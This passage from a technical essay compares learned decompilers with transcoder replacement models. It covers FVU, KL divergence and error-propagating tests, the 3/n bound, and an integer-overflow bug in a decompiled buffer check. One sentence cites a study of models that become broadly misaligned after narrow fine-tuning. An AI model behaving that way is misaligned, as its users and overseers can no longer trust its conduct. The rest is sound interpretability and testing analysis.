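Re-executability, the share of functions that compile, run and pass the supplied tests, comes closest to measuring behaviour. But it misses errors on inputs the tests don't cover. Liu and colleagues found different behaviour in 4.9% of outputs that had passed every supplied test, and *Revisiting Re-executability* (2026) reports 4.5%. Re-executability also doesn't distinguish code that fails to compile from silent errors, which compile but fail the tests. The share of compiled outputs with silent errors is a better guide to how far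 to trust clean-looking code.

### Results on single functions

SLaDe and LLM4Decompile are the usual starting points for comparison. SLaDe (2023) treated decompilation as machine translation from assembly to C. According to *Statistical Analysis of Executability and Program Equivalence in Decompilation*, SLaDe recovered more executable programs than Ghidra. LLM4Decompile (2024) used a larger model and included a version that refines Ghidra's output.

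Kohli and colleagues compared these approaches with newer ones on 500 ExeBench functions. They compiled the functions for nine types of processor at five optimisation levels, with and without symbols, which made 45,000 test cases. The readability column shows the change from a rule-based decompiler's output in an index built from 31 code features.

| System | Compiled with a caller | Passed the tests | Failed, as a share of those compiled | Change in readability |
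|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent4Decompile | 64% | 58% | 9% | +0.05 |
| FidelityGPT | 47% | 35% | 26% | +0.42 |
| SK2Decompile | 53% | 33% | 38% | +0.33 |
| LLM4Decompile, from Ghidra | 42% | 26% | 38% | +0.10 |
| DeGPT | 30% | 25% | 17% | +0.31 |
| SCCDEC | 18% | 7% | 61% | −0.33 |
| LLM4Decompile, from assembly | 14% | 5% | 64% | −0.47 |
| Nova | 9% | 3% | 67% | −0.29 |

The bottom three tools all read assembly. They are at a disadvantage here because they were built for ordinary 64-bit PC processors, and most of the test cases were for other processors. Agent4Decompile, FidelityGPT and DeGPT all used the same language model in this comparison, so the differences between them come from how they use it. Agent4Decompile is the only tool in the table that repeatedly sends its code back for repair with feedback from compiling and running it.

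Feedback from the original binary helps too. Decaf generates 32 versions of each function, compiles them, and prefers any version whose machine code matches the original's. If none matches, a second model picks the version whose machine code seems most likely to be equivalent. This raised the pass rate from 59.1% to 83.9%, close to the 88.3% that perfect selection would have achieved. The same method raised LLM4Decompile's rate from 24.0% to 73.5%. The method works best when the original compiler is known. With Clang in place of GCC, Decaf's rate was 70.5%.

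Even with 32 attempts, Decaf's compiled functions failed slightly more often than Ghidra's. Decaf's overall pass rate was higher because almost all of its output compiled. ExeBench also suits learned decompilers better than real projects do, because its functions are short and compile on their own, while real projects have their own types and headers.

Liu and colleagues decompiled 291 functions from GitHub libraries and compared the results with the originals on automatically generated inputs. LLM4Decompile's output compiled for 90% of the functions, against 75% for Ghidra, but it matched the original on every input for 62%, against Ghidra's 74%. Almost a third of the LLM4Decompile functions that compiled were wrong, compared with about 1% for Ghidra. None of SLaDe's output compiled, because its method cannot handle code that depends on a project's own headers.

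Newer general-purpose models did better without special training. GLM-5.2, an open model from 2026, refined Hex-Rays output and was wrong on 10% of the functions that compiled. DeGPT, which used a Qwen model to make small edits to Ghidra's code, was wrong on 7% and removed only 16% of the placeholders. Neither system matched the original on as many functions as the decompiler whose output it refined did.

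Gao and colleagues had found the same pattern in 2025 with models that are now several generations old. They decompiled 23,400 functions from 130 open-source projects, put each one back into its original program, and ran the program on inputs saved from earlier fuzzing. A function counted as correct if every branch in the program ran the same number of times as before. Hex-Rays passed on 41.8% of functions. GPT-4o, given the Hex-Rays output to improve, passed on 34.6%, and LLM4Decompile on 16.4%. GPT-4o sometimes introduced nonexistent types and header files, or removed parameters that seemed unused but that callers still supplied.

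### Rebuilding whole programs

Most learned decompilers translate one function at a time and don't produce a complete program. Two studies of whole programs therefore combined rule-based decompilation with repairs by a language model.

In *CODEFUSE-DEBENCH*, five rule-based decompilers processed 640 binaries built from 240 small test functions. A language model then had up to 50 rounds to fix compiler errors. One of the models tested, GLM-4.7, produced 1,945 programs that compiled and linked. Only 24 (1.2%) printed exactly the same output as the original, and another 305 (15.7%) got part of the output right. The paper's abstract attributes the 1.2% to the best decompiler, but it is the combined rate for all five. The best, IDA Pro, had 15 exact matches out of 445 (3.4%).

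This test is strict because each program contains a dozen or more functions and fails if even one line of its output is wrong. Of the individual function calls the researchers could compare, 78.5% had matching inputs and outputs. The choice of decompiler mattered much more than the choice of repair model, probably because the model could not restore information the decompiler had lost.

Huang, Liu and Chi (2026), in *Recompilation Is Not Enough*, had far more success with GNU Coreutils, a set of standard command-line tools. They also began with compiler errors. Once a program compiled, they ran quick checks and related tests from the official Coreutils suite, and gave the model a summary of any differences. Of 104 programs, 91 passed, 9 did not recompile, and 4 recompiled but failed the tests. One program passed the quick checks but only two of its five official tests, then passed all five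 after two more rounds of repair.

The main difference between the studies is probably that the second repair model received feedback on wrong behaviour as well as compiler errors, although the programs also differed. The same tests guided the repairs and decided which programs passed, so the 91 successes show that the model could fix the faults reported to it, but are weaker evidence about faults that the tests don't reach. Huang and colleagues did check the repairs for hard-coded answers. The source code of Coreutils is public, so the model was probably trained on it.

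### Readability against correctness

In *DecompileBench*, Gao and colleagues measured readability by having a language model compare pairs of decompiler outputs on twelve criteria, then converted the results into Elo ratings. MLM, a model specialised in decompilation, scored 1581 and Hex-Rays scored 1162. On the usual Elo scale, MLM would win about 92% of comparisons with Hex-Rays. But MLM's output was correct for 20.0% of functions, compared with 41.8% for Hex-Rays. The language model's judgments matched those of two human experts well, but the comparison covered only 30 samples, and a language model may favour code that another model wrote.

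Kohli and colleagues' results are more mixed. FidelityGPT improved readability the most but passed far fewer tests than Agent4Decompile, which hardly improved readability. The systems that read assembly did badly on both readability and tests. In *CODEFUSE-DEBENCH*, IDA Pro and Ghidra did better than the other decompilers on both readability and behaviour. Unoptimised binaries gave the most readable code, but once repaired, the programs decompiled from them were less likely to reproduce any of the original's output than those from heavily optimised binaries.

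Decompiled code can be made more readable without making it less correct, but readability is poor evidence of correctness. Decaf's search chose versions by their machine code, which improved correctness and also brought the text closer to the original source. D-LiFT, another learned decompiler, prioritizes correctness in training by scoring readability only for code that has passed a correctness check.

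Gao and colleagues recommend learned decompilers for tasks such as malware detection, where quick understanding matters, and Hex-Rays or Ghidra where reliability matters more. An analyst can also use both, reading the learned version first and checking important details against the rule-based one. *Faultless* (2026) automates that comparison.

### The resemblance to transcoders

A transcoder is more like a learned decompiler than like Ghidra, because both are trained on examples to approximate a target. Training also pushes both towards readable results, because the learned decompiler imitates code that people wrote and the transcoder has a sparsity penalty.

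Their training targets differ, however. A learned decompiler is trained to reproduce source text, so omitting a condition may add only a few tokens' worth of loss even if it changes the function's result. A transcoder is trained to reproduce the output of an MLP layer, which is closer to reproducing behaviour. But its squared error weights all directions of that output equally, whether or not later layers use them, so a small error can change the network's prediction much more than a larger one.

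## How closely do replacement models match the original network?

Running a network with transcoders spliced in is the counterpart of recompiling decompiled code. In published tests, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on about half of prompts at the low end and nearly 99% at the high end. Those two figures come from such different tests that comparing them reveals little about which transcoders are better.

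Decompiled code can fail to recompile, but researchers can test every transcoder they make, because it takes in and gives out vectors of the same size as the MLP layer it replaces. A bad transcoder runs as smoothly as a good one, though, so researchers measure how far the predictions drift from the original network's after splicing. They do this in several ways.

### Four measures

The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) looks only at the output of a replaced layer. If $y$ is the MLP layer's true output and $\hat{y}$ is the transcoder's, then

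$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert y - \hat{y} \rVert^2}{\sum_j \mathrm{Var}(y_j)},$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over tokens and the sum runs over the entries of the vector. A perfect transcoder scores 0. A transcoder that ignores its input and always gives the average output scores 1, and a worse one can score above 1. Some papers report explained variance instead, which is 1 minus the FVU.

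The other three measures compare predictions. Let $p$ be the original's probabilities for the next token and $q$ the replacement model's. Cross-entropy loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability a model gives to the token that actually comes next. For a text with tokens $w_1, \dots, w_n$, the replacement raises the loss by

$$\Delta \mathrm{CE} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln \frac{p(w_i)}{q(w_i)}.$$

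A rise of 0.1 in cross-entropy loss means that the probability of the correct token typically falls by about 10%. A rise of 3 means that it falls to about a twentieth of what it was. The loss compares each model's predictions with the text, not with the other model's predictions. If the replacement model does better than the original on some tokens and worse on others, the differences can cancel out.

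KL divergence compares the two models directly:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_{v} p(v) \ln \frac{p(v)}{q(v)},$$

where $v$ runs over the whole vocabulary. It is zero only if the two distributions are identical, and researchers average it over many positions in the text. If the original model had written the text itself, by sampling from its own probabilities, the expected rise in cross-entropy would equal the average KL divergence. On text that people wrote, the two can differ.

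Top-token agreement is the share of positions at which both models have the same most likely next token. It is the closest of the four to the pass-or-fail result of a decompiler test, and it also throws away the most information. Three made-up predictions show how it can disagree with KL divergence:

| Original | Replacement model | Same top token? | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 64%, B 26%, others 10% | A 61%, B 29%, others 10% | Yes | 0.002 |
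| A 41%, B 39%, others 20% | A 39%, B 41%, others 20% | No | 0.001 |
| A 95%, others 5% | A 40%, others 60%, spread thinly | Yes | 0.70 |

In the second row, the models almost agree, but a tiny change switches which of two nearly tied tokens ranks first. In the third, the top token stays the same, but the replacement model gives it a far lower probability than the original does. A user who sampled text from both models would soon notice the difference.

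All four measures are averages, so a good score can hide rare failures. An average KL divergence of 0.002 could mean a negligible difference everywhere or a difference of 2 at one position in a thousand.

### Three ways to run the test

A network has many MLP layers, so researchers have to decide how many to replace at once and what input to give each transcoder. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, distinguish three protocols:

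- **Single-layer:** replace one MLP layer and leave the others alone.
- **Clean-input:** replace all the MLP layers, but give each transcoder the input that its layer received in the original network.
- **Error-propagating:** replace all the MLP layers and let each transcoder work with whatever the earlier ones produced.

Only the error-propagating test runs the replacement model on its own. The clean-input test still needs the original network to supply the inputs.

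Decompiler tests differ in the same way. Gao and colleagues put one decompiled function at a time back into its original program, which is like a single-layer test. Rebuilding a whole program from decompiled code is like an error-propagating test. In *CODEFUSE-DEBENCH*, most individual function calls matched those in the original, but hardly any rebuilt programs printed exactly the right output.

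A toy network shows why the scores differ. Its residual stream is a single number that starts at 1. Each of its two layers adds half the current value, so the stream goes from 1 to 1.5 and then to 2.25. The table shows the final value for two pairs of transcoders. In pair A, both transcoders add 0.4 times their input instead of 0.5. In pair B, the transcoder for layer 1 is the same as in pair A, but the one for layer 2 adds 0.607 times its input.

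| Test | Pair A | Pair B |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| Replace layer 1 only | 2.10 | 2.10 |
| Replace layer 2 only | 2.10 | 2.41 |
| Replace both, clean inputs | 2.00 | 2.31 |
| Replace both, errors propagate | 1.96 | 2.25 |

With pair A, the final error grows from 0.15 for one layer to 0.25 for both with clean inputs. It reaches 0.29 when errors propagate, because the layer 2 transcoder then receives an input that is already too low.

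Pair B gets a perfect score when errors propagate because its layer 2 transcoder is about 21% too strong, which exactly offsets the shortfall from layer 1. The mistake shows up in the other tests.

The same thing happens in a large network. Leaving out attention and normalisation, let $d^{\ell}$ be the difference between the replacement model's residual stream and the original's on entry to MLP layer $\ell$. Let $e^{\ell}$ be the transcoder's error on the clean input, and let $T^{\ell}$ and $F^{\ell}$ be matrices that describe how the outputs of the transcoder and of the true MLP layer respond to small changes in their input. Then, approximately,

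$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{clean-input:} \quad & d^{\ell+1} = d^{\ell} + e^{\ell}, \\
\text{error-propagating:} \quad & d^{\ell+1} = d^{\ell} + e^{\ell} + T^{\ell} d^{\ell}, \\
\text{single-layer, after the replaced layer:} \quad & d^{\ell+1} = d^{\ell} + F^{\ell} d^{\ell}.
\end{aligned}
$$

With clean inputs, the errors add up. When the errors propagate, each transcoder also responds to earlier errors, and it may respond differently from the layer it replaces. FVU, which researchers normally measure on clean activations, depends on $e^{\ell}$ but not on $T^{\ell}$. The two matrices can be quite different. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared them for a transcoder at layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, an open model from Google, and found a cosine similarity of about 0.3, where 1 would mean the matrices were proportional.

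### Transcoders that correct for one another

Pair B was invented, but Bushnaq and colleagues found the same kind of compensation in trained transcoders. They used a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters and a cross-entropy loss of 2.71. They trained sets of transcoders for all four MLP layers to minimise the KL divergence of the network's final predictions, instead of the reconstruction error at each layer. They trained some sets with clean inputs and others with errors propagating, then ran both tests on each set.

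The table gives the rise in cross-entropy for ordinary per-layer transcoders. Cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) followed the same pattern. The last row is for VPD, a different method that Bushnaq and colleagues developed.

| Reconstruction | Tested with clean inputs | Tested with errors propagating |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained with clean inputs | 0.18 at best | 2.9–3.5 |
| Transcoders trained with errors propagating | 1.6–2.2 | 0.32 at best |
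| VPD | 0.32–0.42 | 0.32–0.42 |

The transcoders did well only in the test that matched their training. A rise of 2.9 in loss means that the probability of the correct token typically falls to about an eighteenth of what it was, so the replacement model is useless as a stand-in. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that a transcoder trained with errors propagating learns both to imitate its MLP layer and to correct the earlier transcoders' systematic errors.

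Transcoders trained one layer at a time raised the loss by 0.13–0.19 when they replaced a single layer and by 0.56–0.99 when they replaced all four. Because they were not trained to adapt to one another, they avoided the worst failures but could not correct the errors that built up.

Decompiled functions can share a mistake too. If a decompiler puts a field at the wrong offset in a data structure, and every function in the rebuilt program uses that offset, the program may still work. Putting just one of those functions back into the original program would reveal the error.

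VPD, short for adversarial parameter decomposition, gave similar scores in all the tests, including the single-layer one. It splits each weight matrix into a sum of simple matrices, predicts which of them matter for each token, and switches off the rest during the test run. What remains is part of the original computation instead of a new function trained to imitate it, so it has less room for compensation. Training also switches off unneeded parts in many different combinations. VPD can still fail badly under a harsher test that searches for the most damaging combination of supposedly unneeded parts. The KL divergence was 0.83 after 20 steps of search and 25 after 160.

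The transcoders beat VPD in their matched tests, so someone who ran only one test could easily have preferred them. Bushnaq and colleagues, who developed VPD, regard its lower matched scores as a consequence of its faithfulness, which is a convenient interpretation for them. The evidence for compensation doesn't depend on that interpretation, because it comes from comparing transcoders with one another.

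The failures may be less severe in ordinary transcoders. Researchers usually train those to reproduce each layer's own output, which does little to make them correct for errors elsewhere. The result also comes from a very small network. Still, it shows that a single good score measured with errors propagating can't establish that each transcoder does the same job as its layer.

The study also reports the original network's loss partway through training, which helps in judging whether a rise in loss is large. The loss was 2.84 at 27% of training compute and 3.02 at 8%. With errors propagating, the best transcoder result was a rise of 0.32, which means the replacement model predicts text about as well as the original did less than a tenth of the way through training. The last stages of training reduce loss only slightly, so a rise that looks minor can cancel most of the benefit of training.

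### Half of the prompts, or nearly all of them

The 50% figure for top-token agreement comes from Ameisen and colleagues. They replaced all 17 MLP layers of their 18-layer test model (its first layer has none) with a CLT of 10 million features. They ran attention as usual and added no error terms, so errors could propagate.

They chose prompts at random from ordinary text of the kind used in training, then kept only those on which the original model predicted the next token correctly with less than 80% confidence. They did this to remove "boring" tokens, such as the second half of a common phrase, which almost any model would get right. Removing these tokens lowers agreement. Keeping only correct predictions probably raises it somewhat, since tokens that the original gets right tend to be more predictable. Overall, the 50% figure most likely understates how often the models agree on ordinary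 text.

The original was right on all of these prompts by design, so the replacement model was right on only half of them, which is still a poor result for a model meant to replace the original. Agreement improved as the CLTs grew, and CLTs did better than per-layer transcoders with the same total number of features.

The reconstruction errors look much better than the token agreement. The largest CLT for the 18-layer model had a normalised error of about 11.5%, averaged over layers, with 88 features active per token. It accounted for almost nine tenths of the variation in the MLP outputs, but the replacement model still predicted a different token half the time. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a much more capable commercial model from Anthropic, a CLT with 30 million features had an error of 21.7% with 235 features active. The 50% agreement figure is for the 18-layer model, not Haiku.

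Openly available CLTs have errors in the same range or somewhat above it. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026), which presents a software library for training CLTs, reports about 70–80% explained variance for GPT-2 and the open model Llama 3.2 1B, or an FVU of 0.2–0.3.

*What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives a much higher figure. The paper studies systems in which a language model stores facts from past conversations and looks them up later, using per-layer transcoders for four sizes of the open model Qwen-3. For the smallest, with 0.6 billion parameters, it reports that the replacement model's top token matched the original's 98.7% of the time, with an average KL divergence of 0.0004.

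The prompts explain at least part of the difference. Mao and colleagues tested three operations: writing a fact to memory, deciding what to do with a stored fact, and answering a question from memory. They used 50 prompts for each operation and checked one token per prompt. Every prompt ended partway through a fixed output format, just where the model had to supply the next piece of content. For the decision step, the instructions allowed only four answers: ADD, UPDATE, DELETE or NONE. Ameisen and colleagues removed all confident predictions, but Mao and colleagues describe no such filter.

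The choice of prompts can greatly affect a replacement model's score. Suppose a replacement model agrees with the original on 99% of confident predictions and 50% of the others. It would score 99% on a test of only confident predictions, 50% on a test that excluded them, and about 79% on text where 60% of predictions were confident. These numbers are invented, but they show that a single replacement model could produce both published results.

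The sample is also small, at 150 prompts. A score of 98.7% corresponds to 148 matches, and the 4-billion- and 8-billion-parameter models scored 97.3%, or 146 matches, so the difference between model sizes is only two prompts.

The tests may also have run different kinds of model. For their main analysis, Mao and colleagues built local replacement models, whose frozen attention and error terms make them match the original by construction. In describing the 98.7% test, they don't say whether they froze attention or included error terms. In the four-layer network of Bushnaq and colleagues, replacing even one layer raised the loss by at least 0.13, more than 300 times the KL divergence that Mao and colleagues report for a 28-layer model. Very predictable prompts might explain such a low divergence, but so might error terms.

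Mao and colleagues found no features in the 0.6-billion-parameter model that had a detectable effect on writing or reading memories. They say the 98.7% agreement rules out poor transcoders as the explanation. If the test included error terms, it could not rule that out. Even without error terms, agreement on 150 constrained tokens would be fairly weak support for their claim.

### Replacing the layers of an image model

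Image generators have no next token to compare, so a match is harder to define. In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) tested a replacement model for FLUX.1[schnell], a diffusion model that turns random noise into an image over four steps. The network processes text and image data in separate streams in its first 19 blocks, then together in another 38. They trained one transcoder per stream in each of the first 16 blocks and substituted all 32 at once. They left attention, normalisation and the later blocks unchanged, and used no error terms.

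An image's final latents are its compressed numerical form before a decoder turns it into pixels. Over 512 prompts, the average cosine similarity between the original's final latents and the replacement model's was 0.78. For two vectors of equal length, this means the squared distance between them is about 44% of the squared length of either one. This is a sizeable gap, given that the 41 blocks after the replaced ones were unchanged from the original.

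The layer-by-layer errors were much smaller. By the end of training, FVU was 0.04–0.30 for the image stream and 0.001–0.011 for the text stream. As in the 18-layer language model, modest errors in each layer added up to a large difference. In a diffusion model, errors can also grow from step to step, because each step starts from the result of the previous one.

The pictures looked better than you might expect from the similarity score. In ten examples shown side by side, the replacement model kept the overall composition, object placement and style, but changed textures, small objects and sharp edges. Mazur and colleagues judge the transcoders faithful enough for tracing circuits. That seems reasonable for questions about which object appears where, but less so for questions about fine detail. Comparing the original with a slightly altered version of itself would have made the score of 0.78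 easier to interpret.

They also tested the error-corrected local replacement model, which in theory matches the original exactly. The average cosine similarity of the final latents was 0.985 when they used it for the first of the four steps, because tiny rounding errors grew over the remaining steps. It was effectively 1 when they used it for the last step. So a score just short of perfect doesn't prove that a test left out the error terms. Mao and colleagues used the same low-precision number format, so rounding could explain a couple of mismatches in 150 prompts.

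### Is FVU a good acceptance test?

FVU takes little compute and is directly related to the training loss, but FVU and the measures of behaviour can rank two reconstructions in opposite orders. A low FVU alone is therefore not enough reason to accept a transcoder.

The reason is the equal weight that squared error gives to every direction of a layer's output. Let $e = \hat{y} - y$ be a small error in the output of one replaced layer. FVU depends on the squared length of the error, while KL divergence depends on what the error does to the final prediction:

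$$\lVert e \rVert^2 = e^{\top} e, \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, e^{\top} G\, e, \qquad G = J^{\top}\big(\mathrm{diag}(p) - p p^{\top}\big) J.$$

The matrix $J$ describes how a small change in the layer's output affects the scores that the network converts into probabilities. An error in a direction that has no effect on these scores increases FVU but leaves KL divergence at zero.

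An output might vary equally in 100 directions, of which later layers use only 10. A reconstruction that gets those 10 right and gives the average value in the other 90 has an FVU of 0.90 but leaves the prediction unchanged. A reconstruction that gives the average in 5 of those 10 directions and gets the other 95 right has an FVU of only 0.05, but it loses half of what the later layers use.

Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most strongly active neurons in each MLP layer and set the rest to zero, instead of training new features. Ameisen and colleagues had already found that pruned neurons did worse than transcoders on both reconstruction and replacement. Shabalin and Piotrowski got the same result on Gemma 3 4B, where the pruned layers had a fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) above 1, which is worse than always predicting the average.

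They then added a linear correction. If $y_k$ is the output of the layer with only its top $k$ neurons active, the corrected output is

$$\hat{y} = W_{\mathrm{recon}}\, y_k + b.$$

The matrix changes what each surviving neuron contributes but not when it is active. With this correction, KL divergence fell below that of the transcoders, but FVU was still higher. The same pattern appeared in other models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. Adding a direct connection from the layer's input lowered FVU further, to below the transcoders' level according to the appendix, but did not improve KL divergence. Lower FVU therefore did not always mean better predictions.

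Shabalin and Piotrowski take this as evidence that some of what transcoders capture is irrelevant to the model's behaviour. But the comparison wasn't entirely even, because they trained the correction partly to reduce KL divergence, while transcoders normally learn from reconstruction error alone. Transcoders with the same extra training might have done as well. The corrections could also be compensating for one another across layers, as the transcoders in the four-layer network did.

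Neither objection makes FVU a reliable acceptance test. The reconstruction with the higher FVU predicted the original's output better, however the two were produced. A low FVU doesn't guarantee similar behaviour either, as the 18-layer model shows. No fixed threshold, such as 10% or 20%, can separate good replacement models from bad ones, because errors with the same FVU can degrade a model by very different amounts, depending on where they lie and how many layers contain them.

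FVU is still useful during development because it shows which layers fit badly and is a stable target for training. The replacement score measures how much of an attribution graph runs through features instead of error nodes. Draye and colleagues tried to optimise this score directly but found the results unstable and noisy, so they train on reconstruction error as a proxy.

A high FVU may still matter, because KL divergence reflects only the parts of a layer's output that affect predictions on the test text. A direction that doesn't affect predictions there could affect them on other inputs. Transcoders pick up some things that single neurons miss. When Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for features that respond to particular two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature fired on the right phrase in 75.6% of 1,500 cases, and the best neuron in almost none. It is less clear whether the network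 itself relies on such specific features.

KL divergence with errors propagating is the better main test for deciding whether to rely on a replacement model, measured on text similar to what the model will process in use. Clean-input and single-layer tests should accompany it, since they can expose transcoders that work only as a set. A high FVU despite good scores on all these tests is a reason to try a wider range of text before trusting the result.

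## What does a passed test show about untested inputs?

In an example from *Revisiting Re-executability*, a function checks requests to access part of a buffer. Each request has an offset (where to start) and a length (how many bytes to access), and the function must reject any request that runs past the end of the buffer. The decompiled version adds the offset to the length and compares the sum with the buffer's capacity. It passes every supplied test, including requests that stop exactly at the end.

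The sum is a 32-bit unsigned number, so its maximum is 4,294,967,295, and adding 1 to that gives 0. The table shows what happens with an invented capacity of 1,000 bytes if the original first rejects any offset above 1,000 and then checks whether the length fits in the remaining space.

| Offset | Length | 32-bit sum | Original | Decompiled version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | accepts | accepts |
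| 900 | 100 | 1,000 | accepts | accepts |
| 900 | 101 | 1,001 | rejects | rejects |
| 2,000 | 1 | 2,001 | rejects | rejects |
| 4,294,967,040 | 256 | 0 | rejects | accepts |

The first four requests run every branch of both versions and reveal no errors. The last one starts about four gigabytes past the beginning of the buffer, and the decompiled version accepts it. If someone rebuilt the program from the decompiled code, an attacker could use such a request to reach memory outside the buffer. An analyst who only read the code might report a vulnerability that the original doesn't have.

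### Solving for the input

A tester who picked both numbers at random from the full 32-bit range would hit this error about once in 4.3 million tries, and would never hit it using only realistic values. Symbolic execution, which D-Helix also uses, can find the failing input by solving for it.

In *Revisiting Re-executability*, Hu, Wang and Leach build this technique into SymDec, a system in which a language model repairs Ghidra's output. For the buffer check, the search would go as follows:

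1. Run the original with symbols $o$ and $l$ in place of the offset and length. Each path through the code gives a condition and a result. On one path, the condition is $o > 1000$ and the result is "reject".
2. Do the same with the recompiled code. On one of its paths, the condition is $(o + l) \bmod 2^{32} \le 1000$ and the result is "accept".
3. Take a path from each program and ask a constraint solver for values that meet both conditions and give different results. The values $o = 4{,}294{,}967{,}040$ and $l = 256$ are one solution.
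4. Run both binaries on those values. If the outputs really differ, send the input and both outputs to the language model as feedback.

Branches and loops can create far more paths than a computer can follow, so the order of the search matters. SymDec alternates between searching for code that no input has reached and searching for paths that differ most from those it has already followed. It does the second because code that the tests have already run may behave differently with other values, as the buffer check does.

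Hu and colleagues compiled 120 functions for two types of processor at four optimisation levels, which made 960 tasks with ten tests each. From each repair run, they took the first version that passed all ten tests and looked for an input on which it differed from the original. Symbolic search found a confirmed difference in 4.5% of these versions, and a fuzzer given roughly the same time found one in 2.4%. The rates were 6.4% and 3.9% for functions from DecompileBench, and 2.4% and 0.9% for those from ExeBench.

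The fuzzer probably did worse more because of the values it tried than because of the code it reached. In a separate comparison, its inputs ran 94.8% of the lines in the functions, compared with 96.2% for symbolic execution and 81.8% for the ten supplied tests.

The true share of wrong versions is probably above 4.5%, because many of the symbolic comparisons didn't finish. By the end of the repairs, 97.2% of the tasks had a version that passed all ten tests, but only 56.5% had one for which the comparison also finished without finding a difference. For most of the others, the comparison ran out of time or was only partly completed. Even a completed comparison covers only buffers of limited size and leaves out functions that depend on files, global state or concurrency.

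Hu and colleagues acknowledge that some of the inputs they found might never occur in normal use. Those inputs matter more if an attacker can supply them, since an attacker would try to read byte 4,294,967,040 of a 1,000-byte buffer even though no well-behaved program would.

### The 3/n bound

A test run without failures does put a limit on how common failures can be. Suppose a program fails on a fraction $p$ of inputs and a tester draws $n$ inputs independently. The chance that they all pass is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of $p$ at which this chance drops to 5%:

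$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

| Tests, all passed | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in ten million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 2.6 million |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 30 |

If the true failure rate were above the bound, fewer than 5% of such test runs would show no failures. The chance that the rate is below the bound also depends on how reliable the program was likely to be before testing, so it need not be 95%.

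Passing ten tests is therefore weak evidence that any one function is correct, since it could still fail on a quarter of its inputs. The 4.5% from the SymDec study is the share of functions with at least one known failing input, not the share of inputs on which a function fails.

The same reasoning applies to a measure such as KL divergence. If a researcher draws $n$ prompts at random from a distribution and the largest divergence among them is 0.2, then with 95% confidence at most about $3/n$ of prompts from that distribution have a divergence above 0.2.

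The bound assumes independent tests, so near-repeats add little evidence. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024), uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso combined 1,000 prompts with 1,000 altered prompts to get a million pairs. They point out that the pairs are not independent and suggest treating them as a sample of 1,000. If no pair failed, the bound on the failure rate would then be 3 in a thousand, rather than the 3 in a million that a million independent pairs would give.

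The bound also holds only for inputs drawn in the same way as the tests. Passing every test on binaries from one compiler gives no bound for binaries from another, so it is worth varying the compiler, as Yang and Nagy did.

A failure rate measured on random inputs doesn't apply to an attacker, who chooses inputs deliberately. If a tester tried a million random requests on the buffer check, the chance that all of them passed would be 79%. The tester would then correctly report a failure rate of at most 3 in a million, since the true rate is about 1 in 4.3 million. But more than four trillion combinations of offset and length trigger the error. An attacker who has read the code can construct one by subtracting any small length from $2^{32}$ to get the offset, and can send only inputs like this, which fail 100% of the time.

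### Replacement models outside ordinary text

Researchers mostly train transcoders on ordinary text and score them on more of it. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) trained transcoders for Google's Gemma 3 models on the same kind of text used to train the models. For the chat versions, they continued training on conversations that combined user prompts from two public collections with replies generated by the Gemma models. The transcoders were not trained on inputs unlike those documents and conversations.

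Researchers sometimes apply a tool to material it wasn't trained on. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) studies models that behave badly in general after training on a narrow task. It uses a sparse autoencoder, which is closely related to a transcoder but reconstructs a network's activations at one point instead of predicting a layer's output. The researchers trained the autoencoder on the base version of GPT-4o with pretraining documents, then applied it to chat conversations with later versions of the model. The autoencoder may work well on those conversations, but a good score on documents wouldn't show that it does.

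Bushnaq and colleagues explain why a replacement model is a poor guide to behaviour on new kinds of input. All that ties a transcoder to the MLP layer it replaces is their agreement on the training data. An invented layer with two neurons shows the problem. For an input $x$, the layer and its transcoder compute

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 5), \qquad \hat{y} = \mathrm{ReLU}(x).$$

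If $x$ never exceeds 5 in the training text, the layer's second neuron never fires, so the transcoder can't learn what that neuron does. The transcoder's error is zero on all text where $x$ is at most 5, but at $x = 8$ the layer gives 2 and the transcoder gives 8. This is the same kind of failure as in the buffer check, where the two versions agree until a number is larger than any that was tested.

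Few direct measurements show how well real replacement models do on unusual text. For memorised sequences, such as standard software licences, the evidence is mostly anecdotal. Some people who train cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) have remarked that the CLTs do badly on such text, although it ought to be easy, and cannot yet explain why.

The agent-memory prompts of Mao and colleagues come closest to a test on an unusual format. The replacement model for the smallest network disagreed with the original on two of 150 prompts. Even if those prompts were a random sample of such tasks, the 95% upper bound on the disagreement rate would be about 4%. The KL divergence they report covers only the 100 highest-scoring tokens, so it can miss changes among less likely ones. Their result also gives no bound for other formats, such as disguised harmful requests.

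Arithmetic gives another reason for caution about untested inputs. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues report that transcoders represent addition with features that work like lookup-table entries, each covering certain combinations of numbers. Other researchers have found evidence that language models add by a more general method based on trigonometry. A lookup table can match the original model on every sum it contains and still fail on other sums, because it has no general rule for addition.

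### Simplified models that stop matching

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) give the clearest demonstration of this problem in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, using an older kind of reconstruction. They trained small transformers on strings of nested brackets such as `([]{})`, with 20 types of bracket. To predict a closing bracket, the network has to find the most recent bracket that is still open. They then simplified the second layer's attention module by compressing the vectors that determine which positions it attends to, and chose what to keep by analysing 1,000 training strings.

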